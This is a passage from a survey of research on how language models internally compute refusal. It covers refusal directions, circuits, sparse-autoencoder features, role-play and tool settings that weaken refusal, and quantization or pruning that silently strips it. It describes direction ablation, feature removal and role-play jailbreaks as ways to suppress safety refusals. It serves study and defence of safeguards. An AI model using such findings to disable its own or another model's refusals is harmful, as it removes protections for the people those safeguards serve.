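Models also refuse when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026) compares this with refusing for safety, using 213 sets of four closely matched requests. One set might ask for the phone numbers of an invented person and a real private person, and include two similar requests that the model can properly answer. The researchers tested three chat models and a variant of each that they had trained in both kinds of refusal.

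For each kind, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the answerable versions from the average on the refused ones. At the layer where the resulting directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, far above the near-zero value expected for random directions in so many dimensions. They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each unit vector's length lies along a common direction, but this follows from the cosine similarity and adds no evidence.

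The overlap is asymmetrical. A probe trained to recognize safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A signal specific to knowledge refusals became distinct only in the last layers. The researchers conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In their steering test, adding either direction generally made the models refuse more, which supports a shared component, though the effect was much smaller in Gemma than in Llama. However, adding a direction does not test whether knowledge refusals depend on it.

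*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, lower than in the matched study, perhaps because these requests differed more in topic. Removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the types unrelated to safety.

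The researchers also computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 types. On a shared pool of refused requests, removing it turned 87% of refusals into other replies in Qwen-7B, 70% in Llama-3-8B and 81% in Gemma-2-9B. Removing a direction computed from a single type did this for at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama, but up to 74% in Qwen. A single direction can therefore suppress many kinds of refusal, provided it is computed from a wide range of examples.

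When the researchers instead added the directions, each of the 11 raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests together. They compare this shared effect to a single control knob. The effects look similar partly because the main results show strengths at which most of the models refused nearly everything. The wording of the refusals still differed. Some directions produced moral objections, and others produced confusion or claims of inability.

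### Which components write to the direction?

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) traced the refusal direction back to the attention modules and MLPs that produce it. In each of four models, they chose the layer at which removing the direction raised compliance most. They then removed the direction from the outputs of individual modules in earlier layers, rather than from the residual stream at the chosen layer. They started with all of these modules and dropped the least important from the set one at a time, stopping before the effect weakened noticeably.

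| Model | Modules kept: attention, MLP | Share of earlier modules (%) | Effect retained (%) | Compliance using only the other modules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5, 8 | 48 | 88 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4, 7 | 28 | 91 | 34.6 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 2, 9 | 38 | 97 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2, 8 | 29 | 101 | 17.8 |

Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is not diffuse. The results for Gemma and Phi support this, because the remaining modules have almost no effect, but in Qwen they also carry much of the signal. And between a quarter and a half of all earlier modules is not a small part of a model, since each module contains millions of weights.

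The selection did affect utility. In Phi-4-Mini, removing the direction from every earlier module lowered the MMLU score by 22 points, while limiting the removal to the chosen modules and about half of the coordinates lowered it by 2. Losses in other models may therefore be larger than the small ones Arditi and colleagues found.

The refusal direction is barely more concentrated in particular coordinates than a random direction would be. Siu and colleagues kept 51–54% of its coordinates, which account for 95% of its squared length, and present the success of using only these as a second kind of concentration. But a direction with random, normally distributed coordinates would need about 55% of them to reach 95%.

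Among the selected modules, attention modules made the largest individual contributions to the direction in all four models. MLP contributions were smaller and spread over more layers, and two MLPs in Qwen wrote against the direction. However, the selected sets contain more MLPs than attention modules, 32 compared with 13.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Probes could read harmfulness more easily from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, especially in early layers, and this was already true in the base models. But in all 18 chat models, MLPs did more than attention to make refusal words more likely for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This effect was stronger in the chat model than in the base model in every pair. It was also more concentrated near the end of the network,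 with the median share from the last quarter of the layers rising from 23% in the base models to 64% in the chat models.

Siu and colleagues measured contributions to the refusal direction before a chosen layer, while Weng and colleagues measured changes in the scores of refusal words throughout the network. Attention could carry information about harm into the direction, and later MLPs could turn it into the words of a refusal. Weng and colleagues found a causal link of this kind when they changed early attention outputs, which shifted the scores of refusal words. Resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much more of that shift than resetting the later attention outputs did. This account would also fit Zong and colleagues' finding that transplanted MLP weights restored far more refusals than transplanted attention weights.

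Other work finds that both attention and MLPs contribute to refusal. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), MLPs supply 38% of what is written to the refusal direction at the point of decision. The attention contribution is spread across many heads. The top ten account for 45% of the heads' harm-specific contribution, and it takes 67 to reach 80%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that directions estimated from attention outputs and from MLP outputs are equally usable for making models refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model whose MLPs consist of many alternative "experts", late expert layers promote refusal words while late attention opposes them.

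### What remains disputed

These studies all find that refusal is easy to change through a few dimensions of the residual stream. Even the work that finds many refusal directions shows that changing one of them can have a large effect on refusal. Refusal is therefore localized in the activation space of many chat models, by the same definition of localization used for weights and neurons. Llama-2 with its system prompt is a clear exception.

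Researchers still disagree about how many mechanisms produce the signal. Directions that act independently in an experiment might reflect separate mechanisms, or separate ways of disturbing one mechanism that the experiment did not track. The relative importance of attention and MLPs is also unsettled, partly because the answer changes with the layer and the measure. Applying both measures to the same models, layer by layer, would show how much of the disagreement comes from these differences.

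## What do circuit studies show about how refusal is computed?

If attention carries information about harm and later MLPs turn it into refusal words, separate lists of important heads and MLPs leave out the connection between them. A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections through which they carry out a computation. To describe one, researchers must find which components act first, where their output goes, and which others can make up for a lost component.

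### Testing connections with activation patching

If removing an early head weakens the output of a later one, the early head affects the later one, but it may not normally pass on information about harm. Activation patching is a better test because it uses values from a real run instead of zeros. The experimenter runs the model on a harmful request and on a matched harmless one, then repeats the harmful run with one component's activation copied from the harmless run:

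$$\tilde{h} = m \odot h_{\text{harmless}} + (1-m) \odot h_{\text{harmful}}$$

The mask $m$ is one for the component under test and zero elsewhere. Let $R$ be a measure of refusal, such as the gap between the scores of refusal words and compliant words. The share of the difference between the two runs that patching removes is

$$\frac{R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{patched}}}{R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}$$

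If $R$ is 10 on the harmful request, 2 on the harmless one and 8 after patching, the share is 25%.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for a refusal circuit in six chat models using pairs of requests that differ in a single word. They identified "detection heads", whose attention shifts towards the harmful word. They also identified "refusal heads" and "safety neurons", which write along the refusal direction during the reply. Removing detection heads or safety neurons weakened the refusal heads' contribution to that direction, while removing random heads or neurons had little effect.

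They then patched only the detection heads. In five models, copying the heads' output from the harmless run into the harmful one closed 19.5–34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. Copying in the other direction closed 39.4–70.6%. The detection heads therefore influence the refusal heads, but in the harmful run most of the signal must reach them by other routes. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%. These figures measure an internal signal, not whether the model refused.

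Chu and colleagues also strengthened the components they had found. This raised the average share of safe replies under adversarial-suffix attacks from 43% to about 70%, but over-refusal also rose in five of the six models, by up to 17 points.

### A trigger with almost no direct effect

A component can start a computation while contributing little to the output directly. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes such a case in Qwen3-8B, using politically sensitive questions and matched controls. One attention head near the middle of the network ranked 292nd of 1,152 by direct contribution to refusal words. Yet it had the clearest combined effect of the ten heads tested by patching in both directions. Removing it also reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads tested.

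Frank calls the early head a gate and the later heads amplifiers, and found a similar order in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. "Gate" suggests more control than the experiments show, since patching the early head closed 1.1% of the measured gap in Qwen, 3.4% in Phi and 8.5% in Gemma.

The effect on actual replies was also small. Human raters judged Phi-4-mini's answers to 33 harmful requests under each condition:

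| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in one layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A different group of 26 heads | 14 |

Refusal in Phi-4-mini seems to depend on heads in several layers, although Frank did not compare the group of ten heads with ten random ones. In Gemma, an intervention across several layers changed only one of 30 refusals.

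Other searches have found no compact attention circuit. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports zeroing each of the 336 heads in a small Qwen model without finding one. Removing attention more broadly produced gibberish. The circuit may also depend on how developers trained the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found the largest effect in an attention head after ordinary fine-tuning, but in an MLP after training on examples with written reasoning.

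### Sparse autoencoders and dormant features

Heads, MLPs and even single neurons often mix unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a list of many thousands:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

The list $z$ gives the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros. Each feature has its own direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The vector $\hat{h}$ approximates the original activation $h$. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

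Removing a set of features $S$ means subtracting their contributions:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i\, d_i$$

Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place. The formula also implies that removing a feature with strength zero does nothing, so one result in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) is surprising.

The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with 861 harmful requests. For each request, they collected the features in each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They tested these features in random blocks of five and discarded any block whose removal hardly changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals often do. They repeated this three times with different random blocks and kept only the features that survived every time.

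| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate, intact model (%) | 0.5 | 8 |
| Compliance rate, features removed (%) | 33 | 70 |
| Distinct features over all requests | 2,538 | 110 |
| Of these, inactive on the requests | 1,656 | 77 |

Removing an equal number of random active features produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma. The selected features clearly matter for refusal. Llama's set is small, but Gemma's is much larger, and Gemma still refused most requests after it was removed.

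Most of the selected features were inactive on the requests for which they were supposedly critical, so removing them should have changed nothing. But when Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They infer that removing some features switches on others that help to maintain refusal, which is a form of self-repair. They observed this directly in Llama, where 74% of the dormant features became active after they removed the active ones.

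It is less clear that these features are a backup for detecting harm. About 97% of the reactivated features in Llama were active on the marker that opens every text. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so activations at this marker cannot contain information about the request, which comes later. Removing features may have disturbed the model in a general way that happened to favour refusal. Strengthening the dormant features at the opening marker did make Gemma call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it, but it mostly made Llama produce stray repetitions of "no".

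The team also searched for features that interact with the first set. Removing only these new features was enough to disrupt refusal for 330 of 372 requests in Llama, but for only 3% in Gemma. Llama therefore has at least two sets of features whose removal disrupts refusal. Removing the new set also switched off an average of 12% of the active features in the original set and weakened the rest by 81%, so the two sets are probably not separate mechanisms.

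The features are hard to interpret. Most of their automatic descriptions refer to programming or punctuation. When three people assigned a sample of the features to categories of harm, their labels matched those based on activation only 13% of the time. Prakash and colleagues also cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so another autoencoder might give quite different counts.

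### Why patching and pruning can disagree

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, the components that rank high in patching are not the ones whose damage hurts refusal most. Their paper, *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, reports this for LLaVA-1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images. The model has an image encoder, a language model, and a *projector* that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use.

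The test set contains 420 harmful inputs, each paired with a matched harmless version. In 226 pairs the harm is in the text, in 150 it is in the image, and in 44 it is in writing within the image. The model was first compressed with ordinary, untargeted methods, either using Wanda to remove the lowest-scoring weights or rounding weights to 4 bits. A judge model separated coherent refusals from incoherent replies.

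| Compression | Genuine refusal (%) | Incoherent (%) | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% pruned | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% pruned | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| 30% pruned | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% pruned | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 4-bit rounding | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

The intact model already complied with most harmful inputs, so pruning could not remove much refusal. At 50% pruning, compliance fell below its original level, but only because more than a fifth of the replies made no sense. The smallest changes could be due to chance, since two percentage points represent about eight replies.

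The team then used patching to rank 81 components by their effect on the gap between refusal and compliant words. The projector came first with a score of 0.461, followed by attention modules and MLPs in the middle layers. To test the ranking, they pruned half the weights in selected components only.

| Components pruned by half | Genuine refusal (%) | Incoherent (%) | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
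| Projector only | 35.8 | 1.0 | 63.2 |
| 30 ranked highest by patching | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.4 |
| 30 random (average of ten trials) | 32.6 | 2.2 | 65.2 |
| The other 51 | 27.7 | 12.6 | 59.7 |

Pruning the 30 highest-ranked components did no more damage to refusal than pruning 30 random ones. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal is distributed and that even the projector is not uniquely required.

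However, patching replaces a component's whole output, whereas Wanda keeps the half of its weights that contribute most to that output. The model may therefore still need the projector, even though it can refuse with half of the projector's weights missing. The random sets are also a weak control, because if the team drew them from all 81 components, each would contain about 11 of the top 30 on average.

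The patching score and the pruning results also reflect different inputs. The projector processes only images, and in the 226 text pairs both versions have the same image. Copying its output between those runs should change nothing, so its high patching score must come from the other pairs, while the pruning results average over all 420 inputs. Finally, a component that carries a strong signal about harm would score high in patching, but damaging it would do little if the model also receives that signal from elsewhere.

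### How compression changes circuits and features

Elluru and colleagues also compared circuits and features before and after compression, but in two other models, BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5-7B, and on questions about the colour and size of objects. They compressed only the image encoder and the part that connects it to the language model. To compare circuits, they calculated the Jaccard index between the 25 most important components before and after compression, and did the same for the 25 least important. To compare features, they trained a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one list of features. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the directions of a shared feature in the two models.

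| Model and compression | Overlap, most important | Overlap, least important | Features shared | Similarity of shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-VQA, 50% pruned | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| BLIP-VQA, 4-bit | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| LLaVA, 50% pruned | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA, 4-bit | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Pruning kept nearly all of the models' features but changed their directions a great deal. Rounding replaced more features but changed the remaining ones less. The team concludes that pruning preserves circuits better than rounding does. That conclusion depends mostly on the least important components, since the overlap among the most important ones was slightly higher after rounding. However, the order within the top 25 changed more after rounding, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, compared with 0.7 or more after pruning. These results don't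 explain why LLaVA-1.6 lost refusal, because the team did not measure the refusal circuit before and after compression.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Researchers can also study a circuit by changing the context of a request and seeing where the signal weakens. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared harmful and harmless requests with and without a role-play scenario. Role-play reduced refusal rates from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the model and test set.

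They subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, once without role-play ($r$) and once with it ($\delta$). They then calculated how much of the original difference remained:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the difference along $r$ is as strong as before, and 0 means it has disappeared. If $r = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.2, 1)$, the score is $0.4/4 = 0.1$.

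When role-play had overcome refusal in three models, they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones at the words of the request (a score of 0.75–0.80), but little of that distinction remained at the tokens just before the reply (0.09–0.14). When the models refused despite the role-play, the score just before the reply was only 0.26–0.30, so refusal does not require most of the original distinction. The role-play prompts also lacked the usual system message in every model except Gemma, which had none in either condition. Gemma showed the same pattern, so the missing message cannot be the only cause.

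Adding the missing difference back just before the reply restored refusal in up to 100% of cases at the best settings, but this was tested on the same requests the team had used to compute the difference. Related edits also increased refusal on new requests, but they were not specific to harm. One raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

The team then looked for the responsible components in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads with their values from a prompt without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points. For another part of the role-play prompt, they found an MLP and a group of heads in a later layer. Replacing the MLP's output alone reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 points, the heads' outputs alone by 34.4, and both together by 53.1.

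Holding the later heads at their original outputs made no difference to the MLP's effect. If the MLP acted through those heads, its effect should have weakened. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore claim that the MLP and the heads have a combined influence, not that they form a pathway. Few other studies of refusal have run this check.

Giving a model tools has a similar effect to role-play. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could act by calling a program. Refusal fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points with tools. It fell in every model once the tools were visible, even when the model was told to reply in prose.

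The models still distinguished harmful from harmless tool requests. A harm direction computed from conversations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.76–0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at the same strength of harm signal, the models refused less often in the tool setting than in conversation. Among the third of requests with the weakest harm signal, refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because the team used a judge model for conversations but checked for the relevant program call in the tool setting.

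Rodríguez and colleagues also report a double dissociation in seven of the models. In each setting, removing the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal weakened it more than removing the neurons selected for the other setting. Each set contained more than 800 neurons. The team had selected the neurons for this kind of difference, though it tested the effects on new requests. The test measured the strength of the harm signal, not refusal itself. Attention heads showed no consistent dissociation, and the neuron result did not clearly replicate in the eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, which has a different architecture.

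### Routing through experts

That model is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. Different requests can therefore pass through different weights, so routing is another step at which refusal can fail.

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) traces refusal through the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b. A probe could detect harmful content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but refusal was not settled until about layer 20. Removing features that were active only on harmful requests eliminated refusal, but adding them to harmless requests had no effect, even at high strength. These features seem to be necessary for refusal but not sufficient, perhaps because later layers also depend on other information about the request. The strong artificial signal may also have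 failed because it was unlike anything the model normally produces.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes a similar delay in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages. The direction for harm was nearly the same in all six languages tested, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the others in the middle of the network. But the overlap between the experts associated with harmful requests in English and those in the Indian languages fell from 0.43 in the middle layers to 0.03 in the last layer. This may be why the model can recognize harm in every language but refuses less reliably in some.

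Adding the harm direction in one pass through the network raised the scores of refusal words for about two layers before the effect faded. But adding it again for every new token turned 65% of harmful replies in the Indian languages into refusals. Refusal in this model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, therefore seems to build up as it writes.

Halving the output of the late attention that opposes refusal in Sarvam-30B turned 54% of harmful replies into refusals with little loss of fluency. Editing or removing only the heads that seemed responsible left refusal at 0–6%, compared with 3% without changes. The head-level test was weaker because most replies ended before the model had committed to an answer.

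## What does ordinary compression do to refusal?

Most of the experiments described so far damaged chosen parts of a model, whereas engineers who compress a model to save memory are not trying to change refusal. Early results suggested that refusal would usually survive quantization. Hong, Duan and colleagues reported in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) that moderately quantized models kept most of their trustworthiness, while pruned models lost much more. But later audits found that refusal fell by more than 60 percentage points in some quantized models and rose in others.

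### How engineers shrink a model

The simplest way to quantize a model is *round-to-nearest*. The software divides each weight matrix into small groups, often of 64 weights, and spaces sixteen allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the allowed values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 1.20, the allowed values would be 0.10 apart. The file also stores the scale and starting point of every group, so a "4-bit" model takes 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64, and 5 with groups of 32.

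GPTQ and AWQ try to do less damage by first running sample text through the model. GPTQ rounds a matrix a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining ones so that the matrix's output on the sample stays close to the original. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest activations and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and people also use the name for its rounding schemes, which can give some matrices more bits than others. The 4 in a name such as Q4_K_M is only the nominal number of bits per weight, and Kaya's Q4_K_M files used 5.

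All these methods work on a finished model. In *quantization-aware training*, developers instead continue to train the model with the rounding in place.

Pruning methods differ in the size of the pieces they remove. *Unstructured* pruning zeroes individual weights anywhere in a matrix, either those closest to zero (magnitude pruning) or those with the lowest Wanda scores. *Depth* pruning deletes whole layers, which makes the model smaller and faster.

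### Fewer refusals with no loss of quality

Kadadekar's 51 combinations cover six models of up to about 7 billion weights, from four families. Six are reference versions. The other 45 are compressed: 34 in GGUF formats, five with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Kadadekar compared text quality on tasks such as summarizing and answering questions, and tested safety with 468 further prompts.

A build counted as a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. The table lists the nine builds that did. BERTScore measures how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference text.

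| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

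Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are on this list. In two more, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality collapsed along with refusal, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Only the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B avoided both problems.

The next table compares the formats. For each format, the last column gives the largest change in refusal that a judge model found in any build.

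| Format | Nominal bits | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Refusal hardly changed at 5 bits and above or in Q4_K_M, although Kadadekar's wider checks rejected one of the six builds. AWQ and GPTQ use nearly as many bits as Q4_K_M, but their largest changes in refusal were about 20 times greater, so the number of bits cannot explain the difference.

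Rounding alone may not have caused such large losses. A 4-bit copy is unlikely to write much better text than its original, so a gain of 8 points in BERTScore suggests that something else changed too. The GGUF builds ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds, and programs can differ in how they present a request to a model. Kaya avoids this problem by comparing each build with an uncompressed copy running in the same program.

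The losses were also smaller on the judge's labels. The largest change for any GPTQ build was 51.4 points, compared with the 68.2 listed for Llama-3.2-1B. No Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the first table would not have reached the 10-point threshold. The larger figures appear to come from the keyword list, which can miss reworded refusals. Builds that lost more refusals tended to open their replies in more varied ways, with a correlation of −0.78 between the change in refusal and the growth in different openings. But rewording can't account for the whole loss, since the judge's labels still show changes of more than 50 points. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels.

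Better quality measures might not have given a warning. Kadadekar correlated 36 pairs of quality and safety measures within each model. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Each correlation is based on fewer than ten builds, so some of the signs are probably due to chance, but no quality measure tracked safety reliably across models.

Changes in the wording of refusals were more useful. A score based on four such changes flagged all nine hidden dangers, plus a tenth build that had narrowly missed the quality limit. It placed 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar set the score's weights and cut-offs using the same 45 builds, and one of the four changes alone flagged nine of the ten.

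### An intact refusal direction is not enough

Kadadekar tested whether damage to the refusal direction might explain the losses by examining the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, with six uncompressed models as references, but did not probe the GGUF builds. In every build tested, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original, even though some of these models had lost more than half of their refusals.

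Three other internal measures also failed to separate the dangerous builds from the rest. Two were the model's uncertainty about its first token and the calibration of its confidence. The third was rounding error in "safety-associated" neurons, which Kadadekar defined as the 5% in each probed layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but the ratio did not differ detectably between builds that had lost refusal and builds that had kept it. Rounding error tends to grow with the size of the weights, so the ratio may only mean that the selected neurons have larger weights.

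Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the refusal direction to explain why quantized models seemed safer than pruned ones. They compressed two Llama chat models and recomputed the direction in each version. Removing that direction still suppressed refusal and adding it still induced refusal, so a single direction could control refusal even after pruning zeroed half the weights.

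The table shows how similar the new direction was to the original. It also gives the compliance rate on 100 harmful requests, measured by phrase matching and only for the original and pruned models. Wanda needs sample text, and both refusals and ordinary instructions were tried.

| Model | Compression | Cosine similarity | Compliance, plain requests | Compliance, adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
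| Llama-2-7B | None | – | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8-bit | 0.996 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | AWQ | 0.996 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 0.351 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.539 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8-bit | 0.990 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | AWQ | 0.994 | – | – |
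| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 0.732 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.902 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer because they keep the original refusal direction. The pruned models fit this explanation poorly. In Llama-2, magnitude pruning and Wanda with refusals changed the direction by about the same amount, but compliance with plain requests was 0.60 after magnitude pruning and 0.17 after Wanda with refusals. In Llama-3, the version whose direction changed less complied more often. Chhabra and Khalili did not measure compliance in their quantized models, so their explanation also depends on earlier reports that such models are safe. Kadadekar's builds show that a model can lose refusal while its direction stays almost unchanged.

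The low similarities partly reflect how the directions were chosen. Like Arditi and colleagues, Chhabra and Khalili searched many layers and token positions for the most effective direction. In every pruned Llama-2 model, that direction came from a different token position than in the original model. Directions at two positions can differ even within one intact model, as the work on separate harmfulness and refusal directions found. In the one pruned model where the layer and position stayed the same, the similarity was 0.902, the highest of the five.

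Cosine similarity also ignores strength. A refusal signal could keep its direction but become too weak to change the reply. Chhabra and Khalili tried strengthening it in the pruned models by editing the matrices $W$ that write to the residual stream in one layer:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^\top W$$

Here $r$ is the original refusal direction, and $\alpha$ is 0.01 for MLPs and 0.02 for attention. If $r$ has length one, the output along it grows by 1–2%. Compliance with harmful requests fell by up to 41% relative to the pruned model, with little change in utility, though one attack became slightly more successful. For plain requests to one Llama-2 model, the 41% drop was about seven fewer harmful replies out of 100. Because the edit was small and there were few requests, chance could account for part of the improvement.

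The sample text used for pruning also seems to matter. When prompts included an adversarial suffix, models pruned using refusals complied less than those pruned using ordinary text (0.13 against 0.24 in Llama-2, and 0.04 against 0.13 in Llama-3). One would expect this if some weights matter more for refusals than for ordinary answers, as Wei and colleagues found.

### How consistent are the losses?

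*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit. It tests 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks, including a new set of 1,067 questions with human ratings of the answers. No method was consistently safest across models, bit widths and benchmarks. AWQ was among the methods that did well at 4 bits, but others did better at 2 bits.

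They found that both ordinary quantization and quantization-aware training could reduce safety, and that training-based methods such as QLoRA did worse. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Safety fell under every method, but it fell further when models were quantized after training. Quantization-aware training makes it hard to isolate the effect of rounding, because further training can weaken refusal by itself, even when the training examples are harmless. Chhabra and Khalili left quantization-aware training out of their study for this reason.

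In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and also found that quantization consistently reduced it. But a compressed model can also refuse prompts that the original answered. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 100 harmful prompts before and after compression. They report how many refusals disappeared and how many outcomes changed in either direction. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the number of new refusals.

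| Model | 4-bit: refusals lost | 4-bit: refusals gained | 20% pruned: refusals lost | 20% pruned: refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Quantizing to 4 bits lowered the total number of refusals only in Gemma, by three. Magnitude pruning of 20% of the weights lowered the total in three models and raised it in the other three. Most of these net changes are small enough to be due to chance, though Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens refusal.

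The keyword scoring may hide some losses. It counted any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "dangerous" as a refusal, so some of the new refusals could be harmful answers with a warning attached. Still, Llama-3.2-1B lost only 5 of 100 possible refusals here, far fewer than in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model, though the tests used different 4-bit formats and different prompts.

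Counting only lost refusals would make almost any small change to a model look harmful. Kaya found that the judge labelled the replies of 8-bit copies differently from those of the originals on 3–10% of prompts, even though the copies predict text almost exactly as the originals do. The overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly.

### Deleting whole layers

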